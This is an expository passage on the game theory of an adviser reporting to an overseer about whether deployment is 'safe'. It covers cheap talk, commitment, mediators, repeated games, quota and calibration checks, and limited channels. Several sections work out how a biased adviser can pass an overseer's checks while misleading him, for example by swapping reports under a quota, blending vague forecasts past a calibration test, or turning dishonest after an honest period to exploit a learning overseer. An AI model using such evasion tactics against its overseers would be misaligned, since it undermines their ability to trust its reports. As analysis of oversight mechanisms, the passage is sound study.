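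The overseer's expected payoff is 3/4 after "safe" and 1 after "unsafe", which averages to 5/6. This is 1/12 more than he gets by reviewing without advice, and a third of the gain full knowledge would bring. He can't do better with one message, because if a message raised his belief in safety above 3/4, he would deploy for certain. The adviser would then get 2 from that message and would always send it.

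An adviser who can commit would use the same messages with the same odds. The overseer no longer has to toss the coin, because the adviser is bound to his rule whatever his payoff from each message. If the overseer deploys whenever he hears "safe", the adviser's expected payoff is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 instead of 1, a gain of 2/3 from commitment. The overseer's expected payoff is still 5/6, and he still learns about 0.46 bits.

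Lipnowski and Ravid generalise this calculation to every adviser whose payoff depends only on what the overseer does. They call a payoff securable if some rule for sending messages, honest or not, gives the adviser at least that much after every message. He can get a securable payoff in an equilibrium if it is at least as good for him as silence. To construct the equilibrium, they weaken each message that gives him more than the target payoff, moving the overseer's posterior back towards the prior until the message gives exactly the target. In the deploy example, full honesty gives him 2 or 1, so it secures 1, and weakening "safe" produces the equilibrium above. Weakening can't raise a payoff that is too low, so the most a rule can secure is the payoff from its worst message.

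In the deploy example, the most the adviser can get is 1 when the belief q that the state is safe is at most 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. With commitment, his best payoff is the concave envelope of this graph, which below 3/4 is the line 1 + 4q/3. Without commitment, every message must give him the same payoff, so he can join only points of equal height on the graph. His best payoff is then the quasi-concave envelope, the lowest curve on or above the graph that never falls and then rises again. This curve fills each dip up to the lower of its two rims, so here it raises his payoff between 1/4 and 3/4 from 0 to 1.

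Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior either the adviser already gets his best possible outcome through cheap talk or commitment would strictly help him. Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, extend the geometric analysis to advisers whose payoffs depend on the state and who send costly signals.

### Credible comparisons, and what they are worth

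An adviser who wants a single proposal approved whatever its merits can tell the overseer nothing useful. If there are several proposals, he can credibly compare them. In a richer version of Lipnowski and Ravid's think-tank example, a lawmaker can choose among many reforms or pass none. Suppose there are ten, each with a benefit drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and passing any of them costs 0.8. Without advice, the lawmaker expects a benefit of 0.5 from each reform, so she passes none.

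In the think tank's best equilibrium, it names the best of its four favourites. The best of four such draws is worth 4/5 on average, exactly the cost, so the lawmaker is willing to follow the advice some or all of the time. He always passes the think tank's least favourite of the four when it is named, and passes the others less often, at rates that leave the think tank no reason to lie. The advice is accurate about those four, but the lawmaker gains nothing from it on average. Knowing the best of all ten would have been worth 10/11 − 0.8, or about 0.11.

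A broker's advice shows the same gap between information and its value. An investor holds 1/2 of an asset, his ideal holding lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the broker charges a fee f per unit traded. In the best equilibrium for both, the broker tells him whether his ideal holding is above or below 1/2, which is one bit of information whatever the fee. But the investor trades less when trading costs more. If he loses half the squared distance between his holding and his ideal, plus fees, the advice is worth (1/4 − f)²/2 to him. This is about 1/32 when the fee is close to zero, and a quarter of that, 1/128, at the broker's preferred fee of f = 1/8.

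### Agreements with threats behind them

Repetition allows the players to reward and punish each other. If the state is fixed and both care about their long-run average payoffs, they can also use the opening rounds to communicate without lowering those payoffs. In 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns used this to describe a simple kind of agreement, the joint plan. It has three parts: a list of messages, a rule the adviser uses to pick one in each state, and, for each message, a schedule of moves that both players follow from then on. The adviser codes his message into his opening moves and reveals nothing more after that.

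Renault gives the conditions under which a joint plan is an equilibrium:

- **The overseer's threat point.** After each message, the schedule must give the overseer at least what he could secure if the adviser turned against him. This is vex v at the new belief, where v(q) is the overseer's guaranteed payoff in the average game and vex v is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. It mirrors cav u, since a punishing adviser can still exploit whatever he has not revealed.
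- **The adviser's indifference.** In each state, all the messages the adviser may send must lead to the same payoff, and no other message may lead to a higher one.
- **The adviser's threat point.** Write φ(k) for the adviser's payoff in state k. For every belief q, the average of the φ(k), weighted by q, must be at least u(q), the value of the average game to him. The overseer can then use Blackwell's method to keep a cheating adviser at or below φ(k) in all states at once.

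Repeating the deploy game as it stands does not help the overseer. He could promise to alternate between deploying and reviewing if the adviser tells him that the state is safe, which would give an honest adviser a payoff of 1 in both states. But once the overseer knows that the state is safe, he can deploy in every round and get 1 instead of 7/8. The adviser can't rely on the promise, because he has already told the overseer everything and has no way to punish him for breaking it.

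Suppose the adviser also does routine work and can stop at any time, which lowers the overseer's payoff by 1/4 per round and leaves the adviser's unchanged. If the overseer breaks his promise, the adviser stops work, and the overseer earns 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, less than the 7/8 he gets by keeping it. The adviser tells the truth and earns 1 in either state, because falsely claiming "safe" would also earn him only 1. If the adviser stops work without cause, the overseer reviews forever and the adviser earns 0. The overseer averages 7/8 in the safe state and 1 in the unsafe one, or 15/16 overall, which is three quarters of the way from blind review to full knowledge. He learns the true state because his reliance on the adviser's work makes his promise credible. Any loss of 1/8 or more per round would have been enough.

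For a long time, no one knew whether every game of this kind has an equilibrium. Sorin settled the case of two states in 1983. In 1995, Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved that an equilibrium joint plan exists for any finite number of states. The proof requires finding several beliefs, some weighted average of which equals the prior, at which the adviser can earn the same payoffs. It relies on a relative of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology which implies that there are always two opposite points on the Earth with the same temperature and pressure.

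The theorem does not guarantee that the overseer learns anything, since a plan in which the adviser sends the same message in every state also satisfies it. But revealing nothing can't be an equilibrium in some games, such as the hedging game of the previous section, where at even odds the adviser can secure more by revealing a little.

### Signals and lotteries

Besides using joint plans, players may talk, coordinate, talk again and only then settle into a schedule. In *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1982, published in a journal in 1985), Hart characterised all the equilibrium payoffs of the standard model. He showed that every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as a conversation made of two kinds of step, followed by a schedule that reveals nothing more.

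In a signalling step, the adviser's move depends on the state, so the overseer's belief changes, but the adviser's expected payoff in each state stays the same. If one possible move gave him a higher expected payoff than another, he would always choose it, and the overseer could not detect this, because the adviser might have made the same move honestly.

In a lottery step, the players choose at random how to continue, which changes their expected payoffs but not the overseer's belief. Neither player can be trusted to toss a coin alone, since he would announce whichever result he preferred. Aumann and Maschler's solution is the jointly controlled lottery. For example, the adviser may prefer plan A and the overseer plan B. Each picks "heads" or "tails" with equal odds, and they reveal their choices simultaneously. If the choices match, they follow plan A, and otherwise plan B. A player who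 cheats by always picking "heads" gains nothing, because the other player's random choice still matches his half the time.

The players can get other odds by choosing from more options. For a chance of 5/9, each player names a number from 0 to 8, and they take the remainder when the sum is divided by 9. If at least one player chooses uniformly at random, all nine remainders are equally likely, so they can agree to count 0 to 4 as a success.

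Hart's theorem describes how the overseer's belief and the adviser's payoffs change during the conversation. At each step, one of the two stays fixed while the other moves, and the expected change in each is zero. A pair of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome at a given prior exactly when some process of this kind starts at that prior and those payoffs and ends, with certainty, at a schedule that both players would rather follow than face punishment. The theorem covers conversations of unlimited length, in which the players insert stretches of ordinary play between messages so that their payoffs build up as planned.

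### When a longer conversation helps

Lotteries can make the adviser willing to reveal more, even though they carry no information themselves. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed this in 2004 for Crawford and Sobel's example. With a bias of 0.1 and one message, the adviser can say only whether the state is above or below 0.3, which leaves 37% of the variance.

In the longer conversation, the adviser first says whether the state is above or below 0.2, while the two players run a lottery with a 5/9 chance of success. If he says "above" and the lottery succeeds, he then says whether the state is above or below 0.4. If he says "above" and the lottery fails, the talk ends and the overseer picks 0.6, the middle of the remaining range.

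When the state is exactly 0.2, the adviser wants the overseer to pick 0.3. If he says "below", the overseer picks 0.1, and he loses 0.2² = 0.04. If he says "above", he has a 5/9 chance of getting exactly 0.3 and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, so his expected loss is also 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04. He is indifferent, as he must be at a boundary. He is also indifferent at 0.4, where the overseer would pick 0.3 or 0.7 depending on his message, and both are equally far from the 0.5 he wants. The risk of a failed lottery deters him from exaggerating when the state is low, which allows the extra message when it is high.

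The conversation leaves 36% of the variance instead of 37%. Both players benefit, because the adviser's expected loss in this example always equals the overseer's plus b². The gain is so small that an overseer might reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort.

Some outcomes require a conversation with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Aumann and Hart's "four frogs", which Renault presents, is a geometric example. Here, the first number in each pair stands for the overseer's belief that the state is safe, and the second stands for the adviser's payoff. The conversation can end only at the four points in the third column.

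| Now at | Next step | Ends at, with probability 1/2 | Otherwise moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | Lottery | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | Signal | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | Lottery | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Signal | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Each point is the average of the two that may follow it, so every step is allowed. The conversation takes two steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than ten is less than one in a thousand. Yet the players can't agree to a limit of ten steps, or any other limit. The last step would have to lead to two of the four end points, and no two of them share a belief or a payoff. That rules out the last step, which in turn rules out the one before it, and so on back to the start.

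Forges found in 1990 that real games can have this property. In her example, some outcomes require infinitely many rounds of talk before a single decision. Aumann and Hart generalised her analysis in 2003 under the name "long cheap talk".

The largest gains come when the overseer acts in every round and the adviser can threaten to stop talking. In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, Golosov, Skreta, Tsyvinski and Wilson (2014) construct equilibria in which a biased adviser fully reveals a fixed state in a finite number of rounds. The adviser first names a group of states that lie far apart, such as "0.2 or 0.8". It is then easy to get him to reveal the true state. With a bias of 0.1 and a true state of 0.2, he wants the overseer to pick 0.3, which is much closer to 0.2 than to 0.8.

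The adviser would gain by naming a group slightly higher than the true one, so the overseer's actions in the meantime have to leave him worse off if he names a false group. These actions are not the best ones for the overseer at the time. He takes them because the adviser will otherwise fall silent, which hurts the overseer as long as there is something left to learn. An adviser who told everything at once would lose the threat of silence, as the adviser in the plain deploy game did.

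### When more talk does not help the adviser

Lipnowski and Ravid show that if an adviser's payoff doesn't depend on the state, he can get any payoff with one message that he could get with many rounds of talk. The overseer, however, can sometimes do better with many rounds.

In the deploy game, however, extra rounds do not help the overseer. His belief can end up above 3/4 only if the adviser is earning 2 there. A signal leaves the adviser's payoff unchanged, so the adviser would already have to be earning 2 before the signal that raised the belief, but he can earn at most 1 when the belief is below 3/4. The overseer's posteriors therefore stay at or below 3/4, and the best split under that limit is the one he already had, worth 5/6.

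A mediator can sometimes achieve outcomes that direct conversation cannot. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study a mediator who works for the adviser, receives his report and sends the overseer a message according to a fixed random rule. The mediator can't check the report. Under cheap talk, every message must give the adviser the same payoff. With a mediator, only the expected payoff from each report must be the same, so payoffs can differ between messages as long as they have zero covariance with the overseer's belief. Otherwise one report would tend to produce beliefs that give the adviser a higher payoff, and he would always make that report.

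In their example, a seller lists a product on a platform with three buyers, two general users and one specialist. The seller knows which kind of user the product suits. The general users buy if the chance that it is a specialist product is at most 2/3, and the specialist buys if that chance is at least 1/3. If the chance starts at 0.2, the seller sells two units, both to the general users, and can't sell more by talking directly to the buyers.

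Under the platform's best rule, if the seller reports a specialist product, the platform announces "may suit anyone" with probability 2/3 and "specialists only" with probability 1/3. If he reports a general product, it announces "may suit anyone" with probability 1/3 and "general users only" with probability 2/3. After "may suit anyone", the buyers think the chance of a specialist product is exactly 1/3, and all three buy. Two buy after "general users only", and one buys after "specialists only". The risk of a less favourable announcement makes both reports lead to 7/3 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. A platform that could verify the product would average 2.6 sales.

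Corrao and Dai prove that this remaining gap is general, because a mediator can match full commitment only when cheap talk already does. Otherwise, the adviser gets less than he would with commitment, because his reports cannot be verified. They also show that for a mediator to improve on cheap talk, moving the overseer's belief in some direction must first help the adviser and then, further in that direction, hurt him. The deploy adviser does not meet this condition at even odds. His payoff rises to 2 as the overseer grows more confident that the state is safe and then stays there, so he gains nothing from a mediator.

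A mediator who works for the overseer can respond to a report of "unsafe" by recommending block with probability 0.8 and review with probability 0.2, and to a report of "safe" by recommending deploy with probability 0.4 and review with probability 0.6. Either report earns the adviser 0.8, so he loses nothing by being honest. If he is, the overseer is certain of the state when he hears "deploy" or "block". When he hears "review", he believes the state is safe with probability 3/4, which makes him just willing to review. He earns 0.9 on average, the most any such rule can give him.

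| Arrangement in the deploy game | Overseer | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cheap talk, one message or many rounds | 0.83 | 1 |
| Adviser commits to a rule | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Mediator working for the overseer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Repeated game in which the adviser can stop work | 0.94 | 1 |
| Full honesty (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 1.5 |

The overseer does best in the arrangements that let him respond to the truth less sharply than he would like. Commitment by the adviser benefits the adviser instead. This ranking is specific to the example, but Golosov and colleagues' construction uses the same mechanism.

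### Players who discount the future

Hart's theorem assumes that no finite number of rounds affects the players' overall payoffs, but real players usually care more about this year than next. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, analyses two players who discount the future at the same rate. The state has two possible values and affects only the adviser's payoffs. The overseer wants to know the state because it affects how the adviser will behave, as a buyer might want to know a supplier's costs.

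Pęski finds that if both players are patient enough and the game offers enough variety in payoffs, equilibria with a bounded number of revealing rounds can come arbitrarily close to every equilibrium payoff. The bound limits how often the adviser reveals something, not when he does so, and he need not reveal everything. Without discounting, the four frogs can circle for any number of rounds, even though the overseer's belief must settle down eventually.

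Discounting also changes which payoffs are possible. In games of this kind with complete information, very patient players can reach the same set of payoffs as players who don't discount at all. Pęski shows that under incomplete information the discounted game allows all the payoffs of the undiscounted one and typically some more.

Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, in *Some asymptotic results in discounted repeated games of one-sided incomplete information* (2003), also assume that the overseer knows his own payoffs. They find that if the adviser is far more patient than the overseer, the payoffs the adviser can get are essentially those of the undiscounted game.

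When early rounds count, an adviser who uses moves to send a message gives up some payoff, and needs a reason to do so. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) isolates this problem with two players who advise each other. In every round, each player guesses how their own coin landed, having seen only the other's coin. Each coin favours one side with probability 2/3. The players can't talk, so they can only pass on a hint by making a guess that is probably wrong.

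Neither player wants to give the last hint, because he would get nothing in return. If the game has a known final round, neither gives any hints, and both are right only 2/3 of the time. If the game has no end and the players are patient, they can reach any pair of success rates between 2/3 and 1. They exchange most of the information early and keep releasing a little afterwards to compensate each other for the wrong guesses.

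## A changing state: checking the record of messages

In the plain deploy game, the overseer's promises were worthless because the adviser had nothing left to withhold once he had told everything. If the state keeps changing, the adviser always has something new to tell, and his old reports go out of date.

Suppose the state flips with probability 1/10 each round, as before, and the adviser truthfully reports "safe" and then falls silent. The overseer's belief that the state is safe drops to 0.9, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70 over the next four rounds, so he has to go back to review in the fourth.

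A changing state also gives the overseer a way to check on the adviser. The overseer doesn't know the current state, but he may know how often each state occurs in the long run. If half of all rounds are unsafe and the adviser calls 90 rounds out of 100 safe, some of those reports are almost certainly lies, though the overseer can't tell which.

### A quota for each report

Renault and colleagues use a small example to show what this check can achieve. The state is L or R, drawn anew each round with equal probability, and the overseer plays l or r. The adviser's payoffs are as follows, where c is between 1 and 2.

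| Overseer's action | Adviser's payoff in state L | Adviser's payoff in state R |
|---|---|---|
| l | c | 1 |
| r | 2 | 2 |

The overseer wants to match the state. His average payoff is 3/2 if he always matches it, 1 if he always plays r and 1/2 if he always plays l.

The adviser prefers r in both states, so a single round allows only babbling. The overseer plays r, which gives the adviser 2 and the overseer 1.

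Now suppose the rounds come in pairs. In the first round, the adviser reports the state and the overseer acts on the report. In the second, the overseer ignores the adviser and plays the action he did not play in the first. So if the adviser says "R" now, the overseer plays l in the next round. Take c = 1.5 and suppose the state is L. The truth gives the adviser 1.5 now and 2 in the next round, a total of 3.5. A lie gives him 2 now and then l in an unknown state, worth 1.25 on average, a total of 3.25. The adviser tells the truth as long as a payoff in the next round is worth more than two thirds of the same payoff today. The overseer averages 3/2 in the rounds with a report and 3/4 in the others, or 9/8 overall, slightly better than 1.

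Longer blocks waste a smaller share of their rounds. Suppose each block has 2N rounds and the adviser may make each report N times. The overseer acts on the reports until the adviser has used one up, then plays the other action for the rest of the block. On average, an honest adviser uses up one report with about 8 rounds left in a block of 100, and about 80 left in a block of 10,000. As the blocks get longer, the adviser's payoff therefore approaches (2 + c)/2 and the overseer's approaches 3/2.

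With c = 1.5, the overseer gains 1/2 per round compared with babbling, and the adviser loses 1/4. The adviser can't return the game to babbling by refusing to cooperate. If he says "R" at every opportunity, he gets r for half the block and l for the other half, which averages 1.625, less than the 1.75 he gets from honesty.

The overseer also has to keep to the plan. Once the adviser has sent "R" as often as the plan allows, the overseer must play l without knowing the state, although r would give him 1/2 more on average. If he plays r, the adviser sees it and babbles from then on, and the overseer gets 1 per round instead of 3/2. The threat is credible because the adviser gets 2 from babbling and would be happy to carry it out.

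### Why swapping reports does not pay

The quota fixes how many times the overseer plays l and r, so the adviser can only choose which rounds get which action. To say "R" in a round when the state is L, he must say "L" in another round when the state is R. He gains 2 − c in one of these rounds and loses 1 in the other, so he has a net loss of c − 1 on each pair, since c is greater than 1. He may still lie occasionally, for example when he has used up his quota of one report near the end of a block. But Renault and colleagues prove that any strategy that does about as well as honesty must be honest in most rounds.

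In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein used a similar device, the linking mechanism, for people who report their private preferences about many separate decisions. Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka developed a version for changing states at about the same time as Renault and colleagues.

In the general result, a response rule tells the overseer which action, or which lottery over actions, to play after each report. Honest reports combined with a response rule give payoffs that patient players can come arbitrarily close to in equilibrium, if two conditions hold:

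- **C1, for the adviser.** Among all ways of reporting that use each report as often as the corresponding state occurs, none gives the adviser more than honesty does.
- **C2, for the overseer.** He gets at least his babbling payoff.

The players also need a public source of random numbers, though a jointly controlled lottery can replace it. At least one response rule must satisfy both conditions by a positive margin.

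There are infinitely many ways of reporting with the right frequencies, but Renault and colleagues show that it is enough to check the relabellings. Write a(k, j) for the adviser's payoff when the state is k and the overseer responds to report j. C1 holds exactly when, for every permutation φ of the states,

sum over k of a(k, k) ≥ sum over k of a(k, φ(k))

This condition does not depend on how likely each state is. Even if L occurs in only one round out of ten, the adviser has to swap reports one for one, so he still compares a gain of 2 − c with a loss of 1.

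A quota can't align the players' interests where they conflict. Another of their examples has three equally likely states. In one, both players want the same action. In the other two, they want opposite actions, and the action the adviser wants in each is the one the overseer wants in the other. If the overseer acted on reports that told these two states apart, the adviser would report each as the other. The overseer can therefore learn only whether the players agree, which raises his payoff from 1/3 to 2/3, compared with 1 if he always knew the state.

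### What a closer audit would add

Besides counting how often each message is sent, the overseer could count how often "safe" follows "unsafe", or look for patterns over three or more rounds. Renault and colleagues show that such tests add nothing if the chance of moving to any given new state is the same from every other state. This condition holds when the states are independent across rounds, when there are only two states, and when the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it.

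In the proof, the adviser makes up a false history, a sequence of states with exactly the same statistical properties as the real one, and reports it as an honest adviser would report the real one. His messages therefore pass every test the overseer could run on them. The false history can be related to the real one in any of the ways that C1 considers, so if C1 fails, the adviser can profit from lying.

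This means that patient players can reach the same payoffs when the state changes only occasionally as when it is drawn afresh every round, though it takes them longer. In 100 independent rounds with even odds, the number of safe rounds typically differs from 50 by about 5. If the state instead flips with probability 1/10 each round, the number typically differs from 50 by about 15, and the blocks have to be about nine times as long to make up for it. If the state never changes, no block is long enough and the result fails.

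For other kinds of chain, patterns in the record can help. Suppose five states, numbered 0 to 4, are arranged in a ring, and in each round the state moves one step in either direction with equal odds. Both players get 1 if the overseer names the true state and 0 otherwise, except that the adviser gets c > 1 if the overseer mistakes 0 for 1 or 1 for 0. An adviser who only had to satisfy a quota would swap these two reports.

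In an honest record, however, the state always moves one step at a time. If the adviser says "1" when the state is 0, the next state is 4 half the time, and 4 is not next to 1. When that happens, he must either make another false report, which earns him nothing, or reveal that he lied, after which the overseer ignores him forever. The first lie gains him c − 1 but loses him at least 1/2 on average, so a patient adviser tells the truth if c is less than 3/2.

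### An adviser who never sees what the overseer does

In Renault and colleagues' equilibrium, the adviser watches the overseer's actions and punishes him if he breaks the plan. Many advisers can't do this. A doctor, for example, may not know whether a patient takes the prescribed drug. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies an adviser who sees neither the overseer's actions nor his own payoffs.

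Jain looks for uniform equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by deviating and the same strategies work for all sufficiently patient players. Quotas can still discipline the adviser by limiting him to deviations that send each message as often as before, which in effect gives him partial commitment. Lin and Liu studied this restriction in 2024 as an assumption about a single message, and Jain shows how it can arise from repetition. If the states are independent, the long-run payoffs are exactly those that partial commitment allows and mixtures of them.

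The deploy game is based on the think-tank problem, one of Jain's examples, so the results apply to it directly. Suppose the state is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in each round, independently of the past. The adviser earns 2 from deploy and 1 from block, whatever the state. If the quota is one half for each report, an honest adviser averages 3/2 and the overseer averages 1, the most he could get if he knew the state in every round.

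Other quotas also work. If the adviser may call more than half the rounds safe, he can report every safe round correctly and use the remaining "safe" reports on unsafe rounds.

| Share of rounds reported "safe" | Chance that a "safe" report is true | Overseer's payoff | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3/5 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

In this range, the adviser gains exactly what the overseer loses. At a quota of two thirds, the adviser gets 5/3, as much as he would with full commitment, while the overseer gets 5/6, no more than he could get from a single message. A larger quota would make "safe" too unreliable, and the overseer would review instead. Each row is an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one occurs, so the overseer has good reason to care who sets the quota.

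A persistent state doesn't change what the adviser can get. With a flip rate of 1/10, he can still keep the overseer's belief at 3/4 after "safe" and 0 after "unsafe" by making his reports persistent too. After "safe", the overseer's belief drifts from 3/4 to 0.7 by the next round, and the adviser says "safe" again with probability 14/15. After "unsafe", the belief drifts from 0 to 0.1, and he switches to "safe" with probability 2/15. In the long run he says "safe" two thirds of the time, as before.

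### Honesty that rests on indifference

In the deploy game, the adviser gains nothing by being honest. The quota fixes how often the overseer deploys and blocks, and the adviser doesn't care in which rounds the overseer does each. With a quota of one half, the adviser earns 3/2 whether his reports are always right, right three quarters of the time or completely random. Reporting correctly three quarters of the time is also an equilibrium, and it leaves the overseer with 3/4, the same as he would get by reviewing. If the reports are random and the overseer keeps trusting them, the overseer gets 1/2.

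A slight change in the adviser's preferences can leave the overseer worse off. Suppose he earns 2.1 instead of 2 when the overseer deploys in the unsafe state. He then gains 0.1 from every pair of reports he swaps, so he will swap all of them. An overseer who trusts him will be wrong in every round and earn 0, although the record will show exactly as many "safe" reports as there were safe rounds. If the adviser instead slightly preferred correct decisions, honesty would be strictly best for him.

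With a quota, the overseer checks how often the adviser sends each message, but not whether the messages are true. A quota produces truthful reports only if the adviser has his own reason to match them to the states. In Renault and colleagues' example, he does because he loses c − 1 whenever he swaps two reports. An overseer who relies on quotas therefore needs to know which mistakes the adviser would like him to make, and he can't learn that from the record of messages.

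The overseer can sometimes strengthen the adviser's reasons for honesty by tying several decisions to one report. In another of Jain's examples, the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability 2/3. The adviser reports the state in one round and must repeat that report in the next, when it may be out of date. If he breaks this pattern, the overseer ignores him from then on. Swapping the reports gains the adviser 1/2 on average in the rounds with a fresh report, but loses him 5/6 in the rounds that follow. The overseer averages 7/3, compared with at most 2 in the partial-commitment equilibria that a quota alone supports.

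### Whether the overseer will enforce the quota

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, also study repeated advice without feedback, but their results are much less favourable to the adviser. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps him but can never restore commitment. According to Jain, repetition in their model does not help an adviser whose payoff does not depend on the state. In that model, the deploy adviser would get 1, the payoff from a single message, instead of 5/3.

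The two results differ because they use different definitions of equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each player to do what is best for him after every possible history. Suppose the adviser has used up his "safe" reports and then says "safe" once more. The quota requires the overseer to block. But if the adviser is honest, the state is safe and deploying is better. Nobody will see what the overseer does, so blocking can't benefit him later, and he deploys. The adviser can foresee this, so the quota does not restrain him.

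A uniform equilibrium allows small gains from deviating, and the overseer gains little by breaking the quota. If the adviser is honest and the quota is one half, enforcing it makes the overseer choose wrongly in about 4 rounds of a 100-round block, or about 40 rounds of a 10,000-round block. In the longer block, this lowers his payoff by an average of about 0.004 per round.

The adviser also has to ignore a small gain from timing. If he is at all impatient, he would like the overseer to deploy in the early rounds of a block and block deployment in the later ones. Suppose he values each round 0.01% less than the one before. In a block of 100 rounds, he can gain about 0.001 per round by saying "safe" 50 times and then "unsafe" 50 times, whatever the state. The overseer would then learn nothing from his reports. In Renault and colleagues' example, a patient adviser has no reason to do this,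 because he would lose more by swapping reports than he could gain from timing.

Which definition is more realistic depends on how the overseer makes decisions. An organisation with a fixed procedure, such as a yearly budget of approvals, can enforce a quota even when doing so is a bad idea in a particular case, but a person who considers each case afresh probably can't. The quota replaces the adviser's commitment with a small commitment from the overseer.

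Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that their game is equivalent to one in which the adviser sends a single message and can also destroy a limited amount of his own payoff. This helps explain why the deploy adviser gains nothing. Destroying 1 of his payoff whenever he says "safe" would make his reports credible, but would leave him with 1 after either report.

The overseer can still gain from repetition under the stricter definition. Suppose every "safe" report is followed by a round in which the adviser says nothing useful and the overseer reviews. The adviser then gets 2 followed by 0 if he says "safe", and 1 in a single round if he says "unsafe". Both reports average 1 per round, so he is willing to be honest, provided a public lottery makes a small correction for impatience. The overseer does what is best for him in every round and averages 11/12, or about 0.92.

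If the adviser can see the overseer's actions, the overseer can do even better. Chiara Margaria and Alex Smolin showed in 2018 that if the players are patient enough, there are perfect Bayesian equilibria in which the overseer is fully informed in almost every round, even when the adviser's payoff doesn't depend on the state.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

So far the overseer has never found out what the state was. If he does find out after each round, he can compare the reports with the facts. A common method is a calibration test, which checks whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For instance, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a 70% chance of rain was forecast.

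Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, analyse an overseer who relies on such a test. He has no prior beliefs about the state or the adviser's strategy. In each round, he groups past forecasts by the number given and compares each number with how often the event occurred in that group. If the average gap is within a margin that shrinks over time, he trusts the next forecast. Otherwise he stops following the adviser until the record improves. The adviser loses more from this than he could gain by failing the test on purpose.

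In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so an honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. The table shows three sets of forecasts for the same ten days.

| Forecasts used | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (honest) | 4 days out of 5 | 1 day out of 5 | Yes |
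| 60% and 40% | 3 days out of 5 | 2 days out of 5 | Yes |
| 100% and 0% | 4 days out of 5 | 1 day out of 5 | No |

The test detects exaggeration but not vagueness. Jain and Perchet prove that in the long run an adviser can pass with any forecasts he could produce by blending honest ones, and with no others. His best payoff is therefore the same as if he could commit to a rule for blending them.

One application of this is to a financial platform that wants to seem precise but also wants its users to keep looking for more information. The market stays in the same state with probability 0.95, so an honest forecast of a good market would be 95% after a good period and 5% after a bad one. Depending on how much the platform values each aim, its best forecasts can instead be 85% and 15%. When the true chance is 95%, it forecasts 85% with probability 8/9 and 15% otherwise. When the true chance is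 5%, it does the reverse. The market is then good in exactly 85% of the periods with a forecast of 85%.

In the deploy game, a calibration test would expose an adviser who swaps his reports or makes them at random. But he could still pass by forecasting a 75% chance of safety in two thirds of the rounds and 0% in the rest. He would get 5/3 and the overseer 5/6, the same as with a quota of two thirds. An overseer who knows that the adviser can see the state could do better by accepting only forecasts of 0% and 100%. The adviser could then pass only by being honest in almost every round. This would not work with the weather forecaster, who doesn't know whether it will rain.

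Passing the test doesn't even show that the adviser knows anything. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 50% every day will pass. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the process can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of events.

The amount of detail in the record also matters. Best and Quigley consider a series of short-lived overseers who rely on a public record of the adviser's past accuracy. If the record shows everything, the adviser often can't get his commitment payoff without punishments that waste some of the gains, even when the record is perfectly accurate. He can avoid that waste and still get the payoff if the record shows only coarse summary statistics. In the deploy game, a coarse record would help the adviser but not the overseers.

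An overseer might skip the test and learn from experience which action works best after each message. Many standard learning algorithms do this by favouring the action with the highest total payoff so far. Jain and Perchet show that an adviser can exploit such an overseer by being honest for the first half of a long game and then swapping his messages. The overseer's totals still reflect the honest period, so he adjusts too slowly. In their example, the adviser averages 28/11 (about 2.55), compared with 2 under the calibration test. The overseer earns 6.4 per round while the adviser is honest, but only 3.8 for most of the second half.

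## Channels that carry only a few bits

The previous games put no limit on how much the adviser could tell the overseer, but many real settings do. A board may give a firm one hour to present forty projects, and a bank may require its loan officers to sum up each borrower in a single grade. Such limits hurt the overseer even when the adviser wants exactly what he wants.

### The ceiling when interests agree

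Suppose the state is safe or unsafe with equal odds, independently in each round, and the overseer only has to guess it. The adviser sees a long block of states in advance and can send R bits per round, where R is less than 1. Let e be the share of rounds in which the overseer guesses wrong, and H(e) the entropy of a belief that gives the two states probabilities e and 1 − e. In long blocks, the lowest error rate they can reach satisfies

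1 − H(e) = R

The left side is the mutual information between the state and a guess that is wrong with probability e. The overseer's guesses therefore can't contain more information about the states than the channel delivered. With half a bit per round, e is 0.11, so the overseer is right 89% of the time.

The obvious way for the adviser to use half a bit per round is to report every second state and let the overseer guess the others, but the overseer is then right only 75% of the time.

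| Bits per round | Correct guesses if the adviser reports single states | Correct guesses at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 97% |

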